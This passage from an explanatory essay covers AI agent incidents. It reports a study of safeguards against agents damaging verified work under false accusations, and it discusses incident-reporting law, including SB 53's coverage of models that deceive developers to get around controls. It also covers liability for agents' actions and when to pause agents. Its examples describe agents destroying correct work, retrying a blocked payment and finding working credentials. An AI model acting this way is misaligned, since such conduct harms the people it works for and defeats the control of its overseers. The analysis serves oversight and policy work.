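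Mao and colleagues also tested three safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3, using Claude Code and three similar programs. Without a safeguard, the agents damaged correct work in 41.9% of runs.

- **Evidence rule:** the instructions tell the agent not to undo verified work without new evidence that it can check. The rate fell to 13.2%.
- **Gate on irreversible actions:** the software blocks destructive actions until the agent cites such evidence or the user confirms a second time. The rate fell to 11.9%.
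- **Gate with a live warning:** the software blocks the next irreversible action only if the agent seems to be accepting blame wrongly or ignoring evidence. The rate fell to 10.8%.

These are large improvements, but every accusation in the study was false, so an agent that ignored all criticism would have got a perfect score. Nobody knows how often these safeguards would stop an agent from correcting a real mistake. A manager who is sincerely wrong may also confirm the order again.

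Until someone has checked the account number with the supplier, the company should investigate without ordering any repairs. It can pause worker B, copy its records and ask which document the number came from. It shouldn't tell worker B that the number is wrong or give it permission to reverse payments.

### Duties to report and rights to sue

The law may require a provider to report an incident before it knows the cause. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the deadline is 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. The duty applies when a causal link is established or reasonably likely, so a provider can't delay its report until it has the kind of evidence that HANSARD would require for a causal claim.

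Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before the Act's postponed high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028.

The Act's definition of a serious incident also requires actual harm, such as death, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If the checker blocks a wrong payment, the attempt does not have to be reported, even if worker B tried fifty times.

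For developers of the most advanced models, California's SB 53 also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and didn't happen in an evaluation designed to produce such behaviour. The developer must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). A payments company that only uses such a model would fall outside both laws.

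Reporting an incident doesn't compensate the victim. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts presume causation in some cases unless the defendant disproved it. According to Sardianos and colleagues, the official notice of its withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025. Victims can still sue under other laws, including product liability rules, but they won't have this presumption, which would have helped them when the defendant holds most of the evidence.

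In the payments case, the supplier would need to show what worker A saw and why it changed the account number. But the company has the trace, and the model provider may have further logs that it considers trade secrets. An accused party can have the same difficulty. Sardianos and colleagues cite research on criminal trials showing that defendants often can't inspect the proprietary systems that produced the evidence against them. HANSARD's published fingerprints don't solve this problem, because a court would still have to order disclosure of the log.

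In the United States, a claimant might not need to explain the model's behaviour at all. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, discuss several ways to hold a company responsible for an agent's actions:

- **Negligent selection:** the company didn't take reasonable care when it chose the agent for the task.
- **Negligent supervision:** it didn't monitor or control the agent properly. This could also cover agents that the first agent chose for subtasks.
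- **Vicarious liability:** it is responsible for what the agent did within its assigned role, if it had enough control over the agent.
- **Product liability:** the manufacturer or another firm in the supply chain is responsible for a defect, in some cases however careful it was.

These are applications of existing legal principles to agents, partly through hypothetical examples, rather than court decisions. Negligent supervision seems the most natural claim in the payments case, because the manager's decision not to require a phone call would be evidence of poor supervision even if nobody could explain worker A's mistake. A company that had recorded an earlier warning and ignored it would find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care.

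### Acting early or waiting

The main argument for acting early is that harm can occur before an investigation is finished. In July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials about 19 hours before the first loss of confidential data. A full investigation of the kind METR wants would have taken weeks. A pause is also easy to undo, unlike the theft of data.

One objection is that frequent pauses also cause harm. Suppliers wait for their money, and an agent that is restoring a hospital's computers may do more harm by stopping than by continuing. Staff who see dozens of false alarms may stop taking them seriously. The best response is to narrow the pause. A company can hold one transfer or revoke one password while the rest of the work continues, and it can have the restriction end at a set time unless someone finds a reason to renew it.

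The case for restraint is that early evidence often points to the wrong agent. In the malicious-operator version of the payments case, for example, the first alarm would be about worker B. Audita's framing tests also suggest that if a company automatically suspended every agent involved in a loss, an attacker could choose which agents to disable.

This is a strong argument against assigning blame early, but a much weaker one against holding the money. If worker B is innocent, a short hold does it no harm and costs the company very little. The company should record the hold as a precaution, so that nobody later reads "suspended on Tuesday" as evidence that worker B misbehaved. If the company keeps extending the hold without looking for new evidence, the hold becomes a penalty and should meet the stronger standard for penalties.
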